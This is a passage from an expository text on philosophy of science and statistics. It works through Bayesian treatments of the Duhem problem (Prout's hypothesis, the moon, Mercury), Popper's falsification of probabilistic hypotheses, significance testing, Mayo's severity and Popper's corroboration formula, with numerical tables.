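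The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach applied the same method to a simpler case in *Scientific Reasoning* (1989). In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that atoms of every element are made of hydrogen, so atomic weights should be whole multiples of hydrogen's. Prout's hypothesis required chlorine to have a weight of 36, but the measured weight was 35.83. The auxiliary assumption was that the measurements were accurate enough to show the true value. According to *The Duhem Problem* (2018), a thesis chapter, Howson and Urbach gave Prout's hypothesis a prior probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.6, because chemists thought the methods of the time were more likely than not to be adequate.

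They treated the hypothesis and the auxiliary as independent, so the prior probability of each combination is the product of their separate probabilities. The measured weight, 35.83, has probability 0 if both are true, 0.02 if only the hypothesis is true, and 0.01 if the hypothesis is false. One way to understand the 0.01 is that 35.83 is one of a hundred two-decimal values between 35 and 36. If the true weight is 36 and the measurements are merely rough, a value near 36 has a somewhat higher probability.

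| Combination | Prior | Probability of 35.83 | Product | Posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Prout's hypothesis true | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0072 | 0.878 |
| Only the auxiliary true | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.073 |
| Both false | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.049 |

Dividing the products by their sum, 0.0082, gives the posteriors. The probability of Prout's hypothesis falls from 0.9 to about 0.88, and that of the auxiliary assumption falls from 0.6 to about 0.07. So chemists who held these beliefs were right to keep the hypothesis and doubt the measurements, as Prout did.

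Dorling's figures for the moon are similar. From the same two priors, the probability of Newton's theory falls only to 0.897, while that of the assumption about tides falls to 0.003. *The Duhem Problem* adds that, by Dorling's calculation, the successful prediction would have raised the probability of Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.996 if Laplace had been right. One success would therefore have raised the theory's probability far more than one failure lowered it, which supports Lakatos's view that a programme can survive a long series of failures if it sometimes succeeds. Dorling thought setting refutations aside was justified only if the theory began with a probability well above one half and no plausible rival could readily explain the awkward result.

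Prout's hypothesis shows how unreliable such a verdict can be. Better measurements moved chlorine's atomic weight further from 36, to about 35.45. In the twentieth century chemists learned that natural chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37, so the measurements had been averages. Chemists had been misled by the assumption that a pure element contains atoms of only one weight. Howson and Urbach's calculation omits this assumption because the chemists of 1815 had no reason to list it as one.

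### How much the numbers decide

Mayo calls Dorling's calculation a homework problem because he starts with the verdict scientists reached and looks for probabilities that produce it. Swapping the probabilities of the theory and the auxiliary hypothesis also swaps which one is blamed. She concludes that Duhem's problem comes back as the problem of justifying the probabilities.

The Prout example is quite sensitive to its priors. If a chemist trusts the measurements more than the hypothesis, giving the auxiliary 0.9 and Prout's hypothesis 0.6, and the other figures stay the same, the hypothesis falls to 0.23 and the auxiliary only to 0.69. Such a chemist is plausible. *The Duhem Problem* points out that Prout's idea was popular in England, while chemists on the Continent were always sceptical. If the hypothesis starts at 0.7 and the auxiliary at 0.6, the auxiliary still falls further, to 0.21,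 while the hypothesis falls to 0.65.

Dorling had anticipated the objection about exchanged priors. In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982), he has the probability of Newton's theory fall only from 0.6 to 0.56, while that of the assumption about tides falls from 0.9 to 0.067. Dorling concludes that the priors of the theory and the auxiliary matter less than how well the theory's rivals can explain the result. In the mid-nineteenth century, nearly all the serious alternatives to Newton's theory had as much trouble with the moon as Newton's did. Dorling estimated that rivals that would produce an effect of roughly the right size held only about a fiftieth of the rivals' total probability.

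In the next table, the priors stay at 0.9 for the theory and 0.6 for the auxiliary, and only the probability of the failed result changes. The last two rows are invented to show what happens when the result is equally likely in every remaining case and when the rivals explain it easily.

| Example | Only the theory true | Only the auxiliary true | Both false | Theory ends at | Auxiliary ends at |
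| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The moon | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| Prout's hypothesis | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Equally likely | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| Rivals explain it | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

With the same priors, a theory can end up nearly certain or more likely false than true after a failed prediction. Dorling gives Marxism as an example of the unfavourable outcome. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism, but they improved. Almost any rival theory would have led people to expect that improvement, so the failed prediction seriously damaged Marx's theory.

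This makes Mayo's objection more precise but does not remove it. The decisive number is the probability of the result if the theory is false, and "the theory is false" covers every alternative, including those that nobody has thought of. She observes that a prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory leaves only 0.1 for all of them together. Dorling's figure of one fiftieth is an informed guess about what a typical scientist of the time believed, and nobody could have checked whether the unknown rivals would turn out like the known ones. In Mercury's case, they did not. A Newtonian in 1880 could have reasoned as Dorling's astronomers did about the moon and wrongly concluded that there was unseen matter near the sun.

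Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science, wanted a treatment that did without most of these numbers. In *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001) he argued that the standard approach begs the question, because people who think Duhem's problem insoluble will not grant the probabilities it needs. His proposal isolates one piece of information in the failed prediction, that the theory and the auxiliary are not both true. If we learn just that, the probability of the theory becomes

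p(h | not both) = p(h) × (1 − p(a|h)) / (1 − p(h) × p(a|h))

The priors 0.9 and 0.6 again show where the formula comes from. The theory and the auxiliary have a joint probability of 0.54. The failed prediction rules out both being true, which leaves 0.46. The theory accounts for 0.36 of that, so its new probability is 0.36/0.46, or 0.78. The auxiliary accounts for 0.06, so its new probability is 0.13. These are the figures in the "equally likely" row. On this account the theory always loses some probability, unless it was already certain or the auxiliary had no chance of being true alongside it. It loses more when the auxiliary was more probable to begin with. When the two are independent, the less probable one loses proportionally more, which Dorling denied was a general rule.

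Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in *Bayesian Confirmation and Auxiliary Hypotheses Revisited* (2005) that Strevens's simplification assumes much more than it appears to. A failed prediction usually comes with a particular result, such as 35.83, which may favour some of the remaining possibilities over others. Strevens's formula gives the full effect on the theory only if the result is exactly as probable when the theory is true and the auxiliary false as it is when the theory is false. Those probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01 in the Prout example, and 0.05 and about 0.02 for the moon. Strevens answered that they had misread his main claim. His formula is useful for describing what follows from the failure alone, but in both examples the verdict on the auxiliary depends heavily on the rest of the evidence.

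Mayo would assign blame without using degrees of belief. She holds that scientists should blame an auxiliary only when a separate test has shown it to be at fault, and that until then they should say the cause is unknown. On this view, the moon's discrepancy alone gave no reason to give the assumption about tides a probability of 0.003. It showed only that astronomers had not ruled out an error in that assumption, and so had no good case against Newton.

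Dorling and Mayo give different accounts of why one telescope's results from Sobral were discarded. Dorling argues that heat could have distorted its mirror, moving the star images from where Einstein's theory put them towards where Newton's did. Nobody could think of a similar fault that would have moved the other telescope's images the opposite way. Mayo stresses that Eddington's enthusiasm for Einstein persuaded nobody and made Newtonians more suspicious of him. What counted was an analysis of the plates that implicated the mirror, which scientists with very different opinions of relativity could argue about. Mayo's account better describes how they settled the matter, but her method requires a suspected fault to test, and there was none in the case of chlorine.

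### Mercury in numbers

Duhem's problem is easier to handle when there is a definite rival, because scientists then don't have to guess what all possible alternatives would predict. Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, uses this to restate falsification in Bayesian terms. In this version, scientists eliminate a theory when the probability of the theory and its auxiliaries together becomes negligible compared with that of a rival and its auxiliaries. Costa applies the idea to both planets, following the physicist Edwin Jaynes.

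For Uranus, Costa compares an unknown planet with the possibility that the deviations were only errors of measurement. The planet would produce a particular pattern of deviations over the years, whose size depends on its unknown mass and distance. The Bayes factor in favour of the planet is

B = (1 + λ)^(−1/2) × exp(½ × z² × λ/(1 + λ))

Here z measures how closely the deviations follow the pattern, relative to what random error would produce, and λ measures how wide a range of sizes the planet hypothesis allows. If λ is 100 and z is 5, the factor is about 24,000 in favour of the planet. If z is 1, so that the deviations barely follow the pattern, the factor is about 0.16, which favours no planet. The first term lowers the factor when a hypothesis has an adjustable quantity, which is why scientists cannot improve a theory's standing just by adding auxiliaries until it fits. But Costa puts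 no Uranus data into the formula, and both hypotheses assume Newton's law. The factor can therefore support Neptune over random error, but it cannot support Newton's law over another law of gravity.

The Mercury calculation compares two theories of gravity. General relativity implies that Mercury's orbit turns an extra 43 arcseconds a century, and Costa takes the measured value as 43 with an error of 0.5. Newton's theory together with Vulcan or a ring of matter could have produced almost any value, and Costa describes the possible values by a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 20. Before counting the searches, the probability density at 43 is about 0.8 for general relativity and 0.002 for Newton plus Vulcan, a factor of about 400. The normal distribution is a little unfair to Newton plus Vulcan, since it gives half its probability to values below zero, and matter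 circling inside Mercury's orbit would normally turn the orbit forwards. Correcting this would halve the factor to about 200.

Costa then treats the searches as a second measurement of how far the unseen matter turns Mercury's orbit, with a result of 0 and an error of 5 arcseconds. This narrows the bell curve for Newton plus Vulcan from a standard deviation of 20 arcseconds to about 4.9. The observed 43 arcseconds is now almost nine standard deviations from the centre, where the probability density is almost zero. Costa reports a resulting factor of about 6 × 10^17 in favour of general relativity, though the stated inputs give a value closer to 7.5 × 10^17.

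That enormous number comes almost entirely from how Costa chose to weigh a failed search. Astronomers looked for Vulcan and did not see it. Costa represents this as a measurement of Vulcan's effect as zero, give or take 5, but nobody made that measurement. The table shows the factor under other choices.

| How the searches count | Factor for general relativity |
| --- | --- |
| Not counted | 400 |
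| Bell curve with an error of 5, as in Costa | 7.5 × 10^17 |
| Bell curve with an error of 10 | 1.8 million |
| Curve of width 5 with thicker tails (a Cauchy distribution) | 8,000 |
| Bell curve with an error of 5, but a 1% chance that the searches missed the matter altogether | 40,000 |

Doubling the assumed error divides the factor by about 400 billion. Allowing a 1% chance that the matter was too faint or too scattered to see reduces it even more, and astronomers who still believed in a ring of dust would have allowed a higher chance. Every row still favors general relativity, by enough to overcome a strong preference for Newton. Costa's claim that the evidence was overwhelming for all but astronomically implausible prior odds depends on assuming that the errors follow a bell curve.

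The figure of 43 arcseconds also depends on auxiliary assumptions. In the 1960s Carl Brans and Robert Dicke developed a rival to general relativity which, in Dorling's example, predicted about 5 arcseconds less. Dicke argued that the astronomers' figure came from a long calculation with many uncertain inputs, that such figures had always needed revising, and that known disturbances would probably move this one towards his own prediction. If so, its perfect agreement with general relativity was weak evidence against that theory. Dorling thinks Dicke's reasoning was sound, although physicists later gave up the Brans-Dicke theory because of separate evidence from bouncing laser light off the moon.

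## Testing hypotheses that predict only probabilities

General relativity predicted a definite number for Mercury, and only the measurements and calculations were uncertain. Some hypotheses, such as those about radioactive decay, the inheritance of traits, or coin tosses, predict only probabilities. If a coin lands heads half the time and its tosses are independent, twenty tosses will all be heads about once in a million tries, so someone who tosses for long enough should expect to see it happen. No finite run of tosses, including twenty heads in a row, contradicts the hypothesis.

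Collecting more runs cannot refute the hypothesis either. If runs of twenty heads keep turning up, a defender can treat them all as one very long, very unlikely run, which also has a probability above zero under the hypothesis. Popper admitted in 1934 that this looked like "a fatal blow" to his method. Hypotheses that predict only probabilities were metaphysics by his own definition, yet physicists used them as successfully as any others.

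### Popper's rule against accumulated accidents

Popper thought probability hypotheses are metaphysical if people apply them without restriction. Suppose particles move at random. There is a tiny probability that, for a while, all the particles in some region will happen to move as the law of gravity requires. If the world lasts long enough, such a period is almost certain to occur. Someone could therefore "explain" gravity, or any other regularity, as a long coincidence.

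Popper proposed that scientists decide, as a rule of method, never to explain a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents. If they can reproduce a deviation that the hypothesis makes extremely improbable, they should count the hypothesis as falsified. Popper accepted that extremely improbable things happen. For example, the molecules in a small volume of gas might all withdraw into one part of it for a moment. But a physicist who saw this could not make it happen again, and so could not tell whether the observation was a mistake.

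Scientists still have to decide how improbable a result must be for them to reject a hypothesis. Popper argued that in much of physics the choice hardly matters, because the number of particles is so large. A litre of air contains about 2.7 × 10^22 molecules. If each is equally likely to be in either half of its container, then 999 times in 1,000 the fraction in the left half will be within a hundred-billionth of one half. Raising the odds from a thousand to one to a trillion to one only about doubles that margin, and no instrument could detect the difference.

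The choice matters much more for a hundred tosses of a coin. An experimenter who neglects results with a total probability of one in a thousand will accept anything from 34 to 66 heads, but at one in a million she will accept 26 to 74. In a note to the 1959 edition, Popper conceded that cases outside large-scale physics need "very subtle statistical methods".

### Choosing what counts as a deviation

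Improbability alone cannot be the test for rejecting a hypothesis. If a coin is fair, every exact sequence of twenty tosses, including twenty heads, has the same probability, one in 1,048,576. Someone who rejected the hypothesis that the coin is fair whenever a result was that improbable would reject it whatever happened. Counting heads instead of looking at the exact sequence is not enough to solve this. In a million tosses, even the most probable count, exactly 500,000 heads, has a probability of only 0.0008.

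Popper made the first half of this point in an appendix to the English edition, where he wrote that a full record of the tosses is useless as evidence about the coin and that scientists have to extract a summary from it, such as the proportion of heads. The other half is that they need a way to decide which proportions count against the hypothesis.

In the 1920s the English statistician Ronald Fisher provided significance tests for hypotheses that predict only probabilities. The experimenter chooses a quantity to measure and decides which of its values count as further from what she would expect if the hypothesis, usually called the null hypothesis, were true. She then calculates the p-value, the probability under that hypothesis of a result at least as far away as the one she got. If the hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and twenty tosses give fifteen heads, she adds the probabilities of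 fifteen or more heads and of five or fewer, which gives 0.041. By a common convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 is called "significant".

A researcher has to choose which quantity to test before she sees the results, because every sequence of results is unusual in some way. If she tried twenty independent quantities on the results of a fair coin, she would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one with a p-value below 0.05. Fisher also denied that an isolated significant result showed a genuine effect, much as Popper required effects to be reproducible. Mayo and the statistician David Cox, in *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference*, found almost no evidence that Fisher and Popper directly influenced each other. They thought Popper might have been able to substantiate his account of falsification if he had used the statistical tests of his day.

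Fisher's test involves only one hypothesis. In the early 1930s Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson argued that the right test depends on which alternatives the experimenter wants to detect. Birnbaum (1977), in *The Neyman-Pearson Theory*, describes their standard example, a lamp manufacturer who tests a sample before deciding whether to sell a batch. He can go wrong by rejecting a good batch or by selling a bad one. Neyman and Pearson set a low limit on the probability of rejecting a good batch and look for the test least likely to pass a bad one.

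Their second error rate can be high when a test is small. Suppose the alternative to a fair coin is one that lands heads 70% of the time, and an experimenter rejects fairness if she gets fifteen or more heads in twenty tosses. She will wrongly reject a fair coin about 2% of the time, but she will miss the biased coin about 58% of the time. With a hundred tosses and a threshold of sixty heads, the two rates are about 3% and 1%.

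In 1971 the British philosopher Donald Gillies tried to turn Popper's rule into an exact one that needs no alternative hypothesis. Roughly, he counts a hypothesis as falsified when the result falls in a region that has a low total probability and contains only values much less probable than the most probable value. A count of 500,000 heads in a million tosses therefore doesn't falsify the hypothesis that the coin is fair, because no other count is more probable. Popper called Gillies's paper "a most important contribution".

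Gillies's rule sometimes contradicts Neyman and Pearson's theory, which Gillies thought statisticians should give up. Suppose a hypothesis gives one result a probability of 0.04 and 96 other results 0.01 each, while its only rival gives that one result a probability of 0.9. If the result occurs, Neyman and Pearson's method can reject the hypothesis, but Gillies's rule cannot, because the hypothesis makes no other result more probable. Rejecting the hypothesis seems better here, but only because a known rival explains the result so well. When scientists have no definite rival, they cannot calculate the second error rate, but they can still learn something from a rule like Gillies's.

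### What a non-significant result shows

Thirteen heads in twenty tosses give a p-value of 0.26, which is far from significant. This does not show that the coin is fair, because a coin that lands heads 70% of the time would also give a non-significant result in more than half of such experiments. But a coin that lands heads 90% of the time would produce thirteen heads or fewer only about once in 400 experiments, so the experimenter has good evidence that her coin is less biased than that.

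Mayo and Cox generalized this. A non-significant result is evidence that a deviation of a certain size is absent only if the test would probably have given a smaller p-value had the deviation been there. Their principle extends Popper's idea of a severe test to non-significant results.

### Mayo's severity

The American philosopher Deborah Mayo turned this idea into a number that scientists can calculate. In her account, a claim passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and the test would very probably have produced data that agreed with it less well had the claim been false. According to *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024), Popper's formal version required the evidence to be improbable given background knowledge, with a probability well below one half. Mayo looks instead at how the whole testing procedure would have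 behaved, including the choice of what to measure.

Her standard example, in *Ingenious and Severe Tests* (2018), is a water plant whose cooling system has just been repaired. The mean temperature of the water it discharges should be no more than 150°F. Engineers take 100 readings at random times. Single readings have a standard deviation of 10°F, so the average of 100 readings has a standard deviation of 10/√100, or 1°F, which is called the standard error. The engineers will reject the hypothesis that the mean is at most 150°F if their average is 152°F or more. If the hypothesis is true, they will reject it at most about 2% of the time.

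Their average is exactly 152, so they reject the hypothesis. That tells them the water is probably too hot, in the everyday sense, but not by how much. To find the severity of the claim that the mean is above 151, they suppose it is false, so the mean is 151 or less. The case that is hardest to distinguish from the claim is a mean of exactly 151. The observed 152 is one standard error above that, and an average falls below this point 84% of the time. The severity is therefore 0.84. For "above 153", the observed average is one standard error below the supposed mean, and the severity is only 0.16. With an observed average x, the severity of "above m" is

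Φ((x − m) / standard error)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a quantity following the standard bell curve is below z. For claims of the form "at most m", the severity is one minus this. The table includes two other averages the engineers might have found.

| m | "Above m", average 152 | "Above m", average 153 | "At most m", average 151 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 149 | 0.999 | nearly 1 | 0.02 |
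| 150 | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.16 |
| 151 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 152 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 153 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

A strict Neyman–Pearson test rejects the hypothesis at both 152 and 153, but severity distinguishes the two results. An average of 152 is good evidence that the water is above 150 but poor evidence that it is above 153, which Mayo imagines would be an emergency. An average of 151 is not significant, but the engineers cannot announce that the plant complies, because "at most 150" has a severity of only 0.16. They can say with some confidence that the mean is not above 153.

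### Why a severity is not the probability of the claim

The figure 0.84 is the probability that a sample from water with a mean of 151 would have an average below 152. It measures the test's ability to expose a false claim, not the probability that the water's mean is above 151. To calculate that probability, the engineers would also need a prior probability.

The difference can be very large. Suppose that one person in a thousand has a disease, and that a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. When a patient tests positive, the claim that she has the disease passes with a severity of 0.95. But if a thousand people take the test, about fifty healthy people and one ill person will test positive, so the probability that she is ill is only about 2%. In *The Certainty Bound*, Pollanen (2026) applies the same arithmetic to research and calculates that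 if one in ten of the hypotheses scientists test is true, and they use the 5% significance level, at most 69% of their significant findings will be true, however large their samples.

Howson used cases like the disease as an objection to Mayo. He argued that if a claim can pass a severe test and still be very probably false, passing is not a good reason to accept it. Dethier lists several philosophers who still press the argument, and one of them, Jan Sprenger, concludes from it that significance testing is logically invalid. Mayo replies that the rate of disease in a population is not evidence about a particular patient. That is hard to accept when a doctor has to decide on treatment, because the doctor would be foolish to ignore the rate. Mayo's position is stronger for scientific theories, since a theory such as general relativity is not drawn at random from a population with a known proportion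 of true theories.

Severity also depends on how the data were collected. Suppose the engineers had planned to keep taking readings until their average was two standard errors above 150. With enough readings they would be sure to get this result even if the true mean were exactly 150, so it would be no evidence against a mean of 150. Mayo (2025) quotes three defenders of Bayesian statistics, including Sprenger, who acknowledge that this kind of stopping rule makes no difference to the Bayes factor. Many Bayesians see this as an advantage, because the engineers' plans did not affect the temperature of the water.

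### The same numbers from a flat prior

A Bayesian can produce every figure in the table's first column without using the concept of severity. She starts with a flat prior, which spreads her belief evenly over all possible means. After she observes an average of 152, her beliefs about the mean follow a bell curve centred on 152 with a standard deviation of 1, so her probability that the mean is above 151 is 0.84. Severity may therefore be just a posterior probability with an unstated prior.

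The numbers agree because the bell curve depends only on the distance between the average and the mean, so the result is the same whether the average or the mean is treated as uncertain. Fisher used this symmetry in 1930 to attach degrees of confidence to values of an unknown quantity without a prior. The statistician Donald Fraser, in *Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?* (2011), reverses the objection by treating the Bayesian figure as an approximation to the confidence-based one.

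The agreement disappears when the Bayesian knows more about the water. Suppose records from similar plants lead her to expect a mean of 149, give or take 1. After she observes an average of 152, her probability is 0.76 for "above 150" and 0.24 for "above 151". The severities are still 0.98 and 0.84, because the test has not changed.

It also disappears for a different kind of claim, even if she keeps the flat prior, such as the claim that the mean differs from 150 by more than 0.1 in either direction. This claim has a probability of at least 0.92 whatever average the engineers find, because she has spread her belief so widely that very little of it can fall between 149.9 and 150.1. If the average is 150.3, her probability is 0.92, but the severity is only about 0.23, because water with a mean of 150.1 would usually give an average further from 150 than 150.3 is. *A mathematical characterization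 of confidence as valid belief* (2017) makes the general point that a confidence distribution may look like a probability distribution in simple cases but cannot be manipulated like one.

Another prior can even reverse the conclusion. The statisticians James Berger and Thomas Sellke gave a prior probability of one half to the hypothesis that a mean has exactly a certain value, and spread the other half over the alternatives. *The "P-values overstate the evidence against the null" fallacy* (2017) reports that a result just significant at the 5% level then leaves the hypothesis with a probability of 0.52 if there are 50 readings, and 0.82 if there are 1,000. The hypothesis becomes more probable because most of the alternatives lie far from the observed average and predict it even less well. Mayo objects that the result comes from the lump of probability on one exact value, which scientists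 often have no reason to believe in.

So severity is a different quantity from a posterior probability. But someone who reads the severities in the water example as probabilities will get the numbers right unless she has other information about the water, which probably helps explain why the misreading is so common.

### Where severity is hard to calculate

The engineers could calculate severities because they knew what readings to expect for every possible mean. Often nobody knows what to expect if a hypothesis is false. Robert (2011), in *Error and Inference*, points out that Mayo criticises Bayesians for having to assign probabilities to alternatives nobody has thought of, but she also needs a probability for the data if the hypothesis is false. *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) calls the lack of a general way to find that probability a serious difficulty.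 Mayo responds by dividing a large question into smaller ones, each with alternatives that scientists can describe. This works for the size of a deflection or the mean temperature of some water, but it does not give a severity for a whole theory such as general relativity.

Robert also objects that hypotheses often border on their alternatives, so no test will usually accept "at most 150" when it is true and also usually reject it when the mean is 150.001. Mayo can reply that the engineers should report which discrepancies they have ruled out, as in the table, instead of a single verdict. There is also an error that more readings do not remove. If the mean is exactly 150 and the engineers accept any claim whose severity reaches 0.98, they will wrongly accept "above 150" about 2% of the time, however many readings they take. *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* shows that the required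 severity has to rise with the sample size if the method is to settle on the truth.

Induction, which Popper wanted to do without, is also harder to avoid here, because rejecting a statistical hypothesis is not a deduction. In *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2018), Mayo concludes that a falsificationist cannot be a strict deductivist. To call a test severe is to make a claim about its reliability, and Popper refused to justify such claims.

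### Likelihood as a measure of corroboration

Some statisticians think that Popper could have measured support for a hypothesis without either severity or a prior. Lee and Pawitan (2020), in *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives*, recommend likelihood, the p(e|h) of Bayes's theorem, which Fisher introduced under that name in 1921. For example, they treat the hypothesis that all ravens are black as one of many hypotheses about the proportion of ravens that are black. If someone sees a white raven, this hypothesis has a likelihood of zero, which amounts to refutation.

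Black ravens support it more gradually. The table gives the likelihoods of three hypotheses after different numbers of ravens, all black. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true proportion of black ravens at least 95% of the time.

| Black ravens seen | All are black | 99% are black | 90% are black | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
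| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.025 to 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.69 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00004 | about 10^−46 | 0.996 to 1 |

Observing one black raven barely distinguishes the three hypotheses. After a thousand, only proportions very close to 1 are still plausible, but a proportion of 0.9999 has a likelihood of 0.90, so the observations don't prove that all ravens are black. At most one of the hypotheses can be true, yet the likelihoods in each row add up to more than 1, so they cannot be probabilities of the hypotheses. Lee and Pawitan argue that likelihood and confidence therefore meet Popper's demand for a measure of corroboration that is not a probability. They go further than Popper would by claiming that finite evidence can justify complete confidence in a general statement.

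One weakness of likelihood is that, for any sequence of twenty tosses, someone can invent the hypothesis that the coin was bound to produce exactly that sequence. This hypothesis has a likelihood of 1, while the hypothesis that the coin is fair has a likelihood of about one in a million. Mayo adds that showing one hypothesis has a higher likelihood than another does not falsify either, since both may be false. To reject a hypothesis, scientists would need a further rule and would have to show that it does not often mislead them.

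Popper had considered Fisher's likelihood and accepted it as adequate when the evidence is a precise report on a large sample. He objected that in other cases vague evidence can give a hypothesis a high likelihood. If a coin is fair, the probability of getting between 498,650 and 501,350 heads in a million tosses is 0.993. The probability of getting a proportion of heads between 0.365 and 0.635 in a hundred tosses is about the same, though this wider range is much easier to hit even if the coin is biased. Popper's own measure of corroboration, C(h,e), therefore also takes account of how improbable the evidence would be without the hypothesis.

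## Corroboration: what a hypothesis gains by surviving tests

In 1934 Popper thought scientists could often compare how well two hypotheses had stood up to their tests without attaching numbers to either. He added a formula for corroboration twenty years later, and most of the criticism since then has been about that formula.

### A report with a date on it

For Popper, a scientist can appraise a hypothesis using only the hypothesis itself and the basic statements that scientists have accepted. He does not call a hypothesis corroborated merely because it is compatible with those statements, since anyone can invent any number of hypotheses that fit them. Some of the statements must be successful predictions that scientists obtained by trying to refute the hypothesis.

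Popper judged how well a hypothesis is corroborated mainly by how easily it could have failed its tests, rather than by how many it had passed. People have observed black crows far more often than they have measured the charge of the electron, yet Popper considered the physicist Robert Millikan's value for the charge better corroborated than "All crows are black", because it is a precise number that any careful measurement could contradict. Repeating a test many times adds little corroboration, while success in a new field of application can add a great deal. The prophecies of palmists gain no corroboration when they come true, because they are so vague that they could hardly have failed.

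Soon after Popper wrote this, physicists found that Millikan's value for the electron's charge was about 0.6% too low, because he had used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. The hypothesis had been false all along, but it was still correct to say that the measurements available in 1930 corroborated it well. Unlike truth, corroboration is always relative to the statements that scientists have accepted up to some time. Popper points out that people say a theory is hardly corroborated so far, but never that it is hardly true so far.

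Popper later defined corroboration as "an evaluating report of past performance" that is, like preference, "essentially comparative" (quoted in Sprenger 2015, *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration*). It compares competing hypotheses at a given time, such as Einstein's and Newton's theories of gravity after the 1919 eclipse.

Popper denied that a hypothesis's corroboration implies anything about its future performance. The appraisal follows deductively from the hypothesis and the accepted statements about past tests, so it cannot contain more than they do. If a good record made success in the next test more likely, Popper would have to justify inferring the future from the past, which is Hume's problem of induction. He avoids the problem by treating corroboration as only a record of past tests, but this leaves it unclear why anyone should rely on a well-corroborated theory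 when they have to act.

### Severe and sincere tests

Popper later expressed the severity of a test as the ratio p(e|h)/p(e), with both probabilities relative to background knowledge. If a hypothesis implies a result that would otherwise have a probability of 0.1, the severity is 10. He also required that the evidence come from sincere attempts to refute the hypothesis. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* explains that this is a requirement on the test, not on the researcher's state of mind. A physicist who badly wants her theory to pass can still test it sincerely if the predicted result is improbable on background knowledge and a serious rival theory predicts something else. Publishing an experiment's plan in advance therefore does not help others judge a test's severity in Popper's sense, though it can in Mayo's, which depends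 on how the researcher selected her data and hypotheses.

Popper conceded that nobody can fully formalize sincerity. Norton sees a difficulty here, because scientists must know a theory's history as well as the evidence to appraise it. Unlike Popper, Keynes had held that it makes no difference whether someone proposed a hypothesis before or after finding the evidence for it.

The demand for severity also has no natural stopping point. Each further success that was not already certain makes the combined results less probable without the hypothesis, so the tests taken together become more severe. Rowbottom (2008), in *The big test of corroboration*, concludes that the severest test of a hypothesis is to perform all possible tests, and that Popper's call for the severest tests is therefore a call to perform them all.

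### "Degree of confirmation"

Popper's German term was *Grad der Bewährung*, roughly the degree to which something has proved itself. Carnap translated it in 1936 as "degree of confirmation", and the phrase caught on. Popper disliked it because "confirm" suggests establishing something firmly. In a letter of about 1939 he proposed "corroboration" instead, but Carnap declined, and Popper used "confirmation" himself for some years, thinking that the choice of word did not matter. By 1950 Carnap was using "degree of confirmation" for a logical probability, a meaning Popper had wanted his term to exclude.

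Popper used one throw of a die to show that this mixes up two things. Before the throw, "six" has a probability of 1/6 and "not six" has 5/6. Then someone reveals that the number is even. The probability of "six" rises to 1/3 and that of "not six" falls to 2/3. The information supports "six" and counts against "not six", but anyone who measures confirmation by probability has to say that it confirms "not six" more strongly, because "not six" is still more probable. Popper compared this to saying that one thing is warm and another is not, but that the second is warmer.

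In Carnap's book, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability, but the degree of confirmation is the probability itself. In a later edition he separated the two ideas, calling the first "increase in firmness" and the second "firmness". The die example is no problem for a Bayesian who measures support by the change in probability. Rowbottom points out in *In defence of Popper on the logical possibility of universal laws* (2006) that Popper's argument in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* was against identifying corroboration with logical probability, not against Bayesianism.

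### Popper's formula

In 1954 Popper published a list of conditions for a measure of corroboration, with a formula to show that one measure could satisfy them all. He soon gave a simpler version, which amounts to this:

C(h,e) = [p(e|h) − p(e)] / [p(e) + (1 − p(h)) × p(e|h)]

The numerator is the difference the hypothesis makes to the probability of the evidence. If the evidence refutes the hypothesis, p(e|h) is 0 and the result is −1. If the evidence is irrelevant, p(e|h) equals p(e) and the result is 0. The degree of corroboration cannot exceed 1 − p(h), which is Popper's measure of content, Ct(h). A hypothesis that rules out little therefore cannot become well corroborated, and a tautology always gets 0.

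The formula deals with Popper's complaint about likelihood, that vague and precise reports on a coin can give the hypothesis that it is fair the same likelihood, 0.993. Popper takes the probability of a report to be the width of the range it allows. That is 0.0027 for his precise report on a million tosses and 0.27 for his vague report on a hundred. The degrees of corroboration are then 0.995 and 0.57. (Popper printed 0.76 for the vague report, which is the value for a range half as wide.)

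He also applied the formula to a law that has passed n severe tests. He gave the law a probability of 0, for the reasons in his case against probable hypotheses. He treated every possible number of successes, from none to n, as equally probable, so p(e) is 1/(n + 1). The formula then reduces to n/(n + 2), which is 0.83 after ten tests and 0.98 after a hundred. Under a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the probability that the next case will also conform is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Popper suggested that people found Laplace's rule convincing because they confused its results with degrees of corroboration, which are very close to them.

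The next table applies the formula to one piece of evidence with a probability of 0.1.

| Hypothesis | Prior | p(e\|h) | Posterior | Corroboration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold, and predicts the evidence | 0.01 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Less bold, and predicts the evidence | 0.05 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Claims only that the evidence would occur | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
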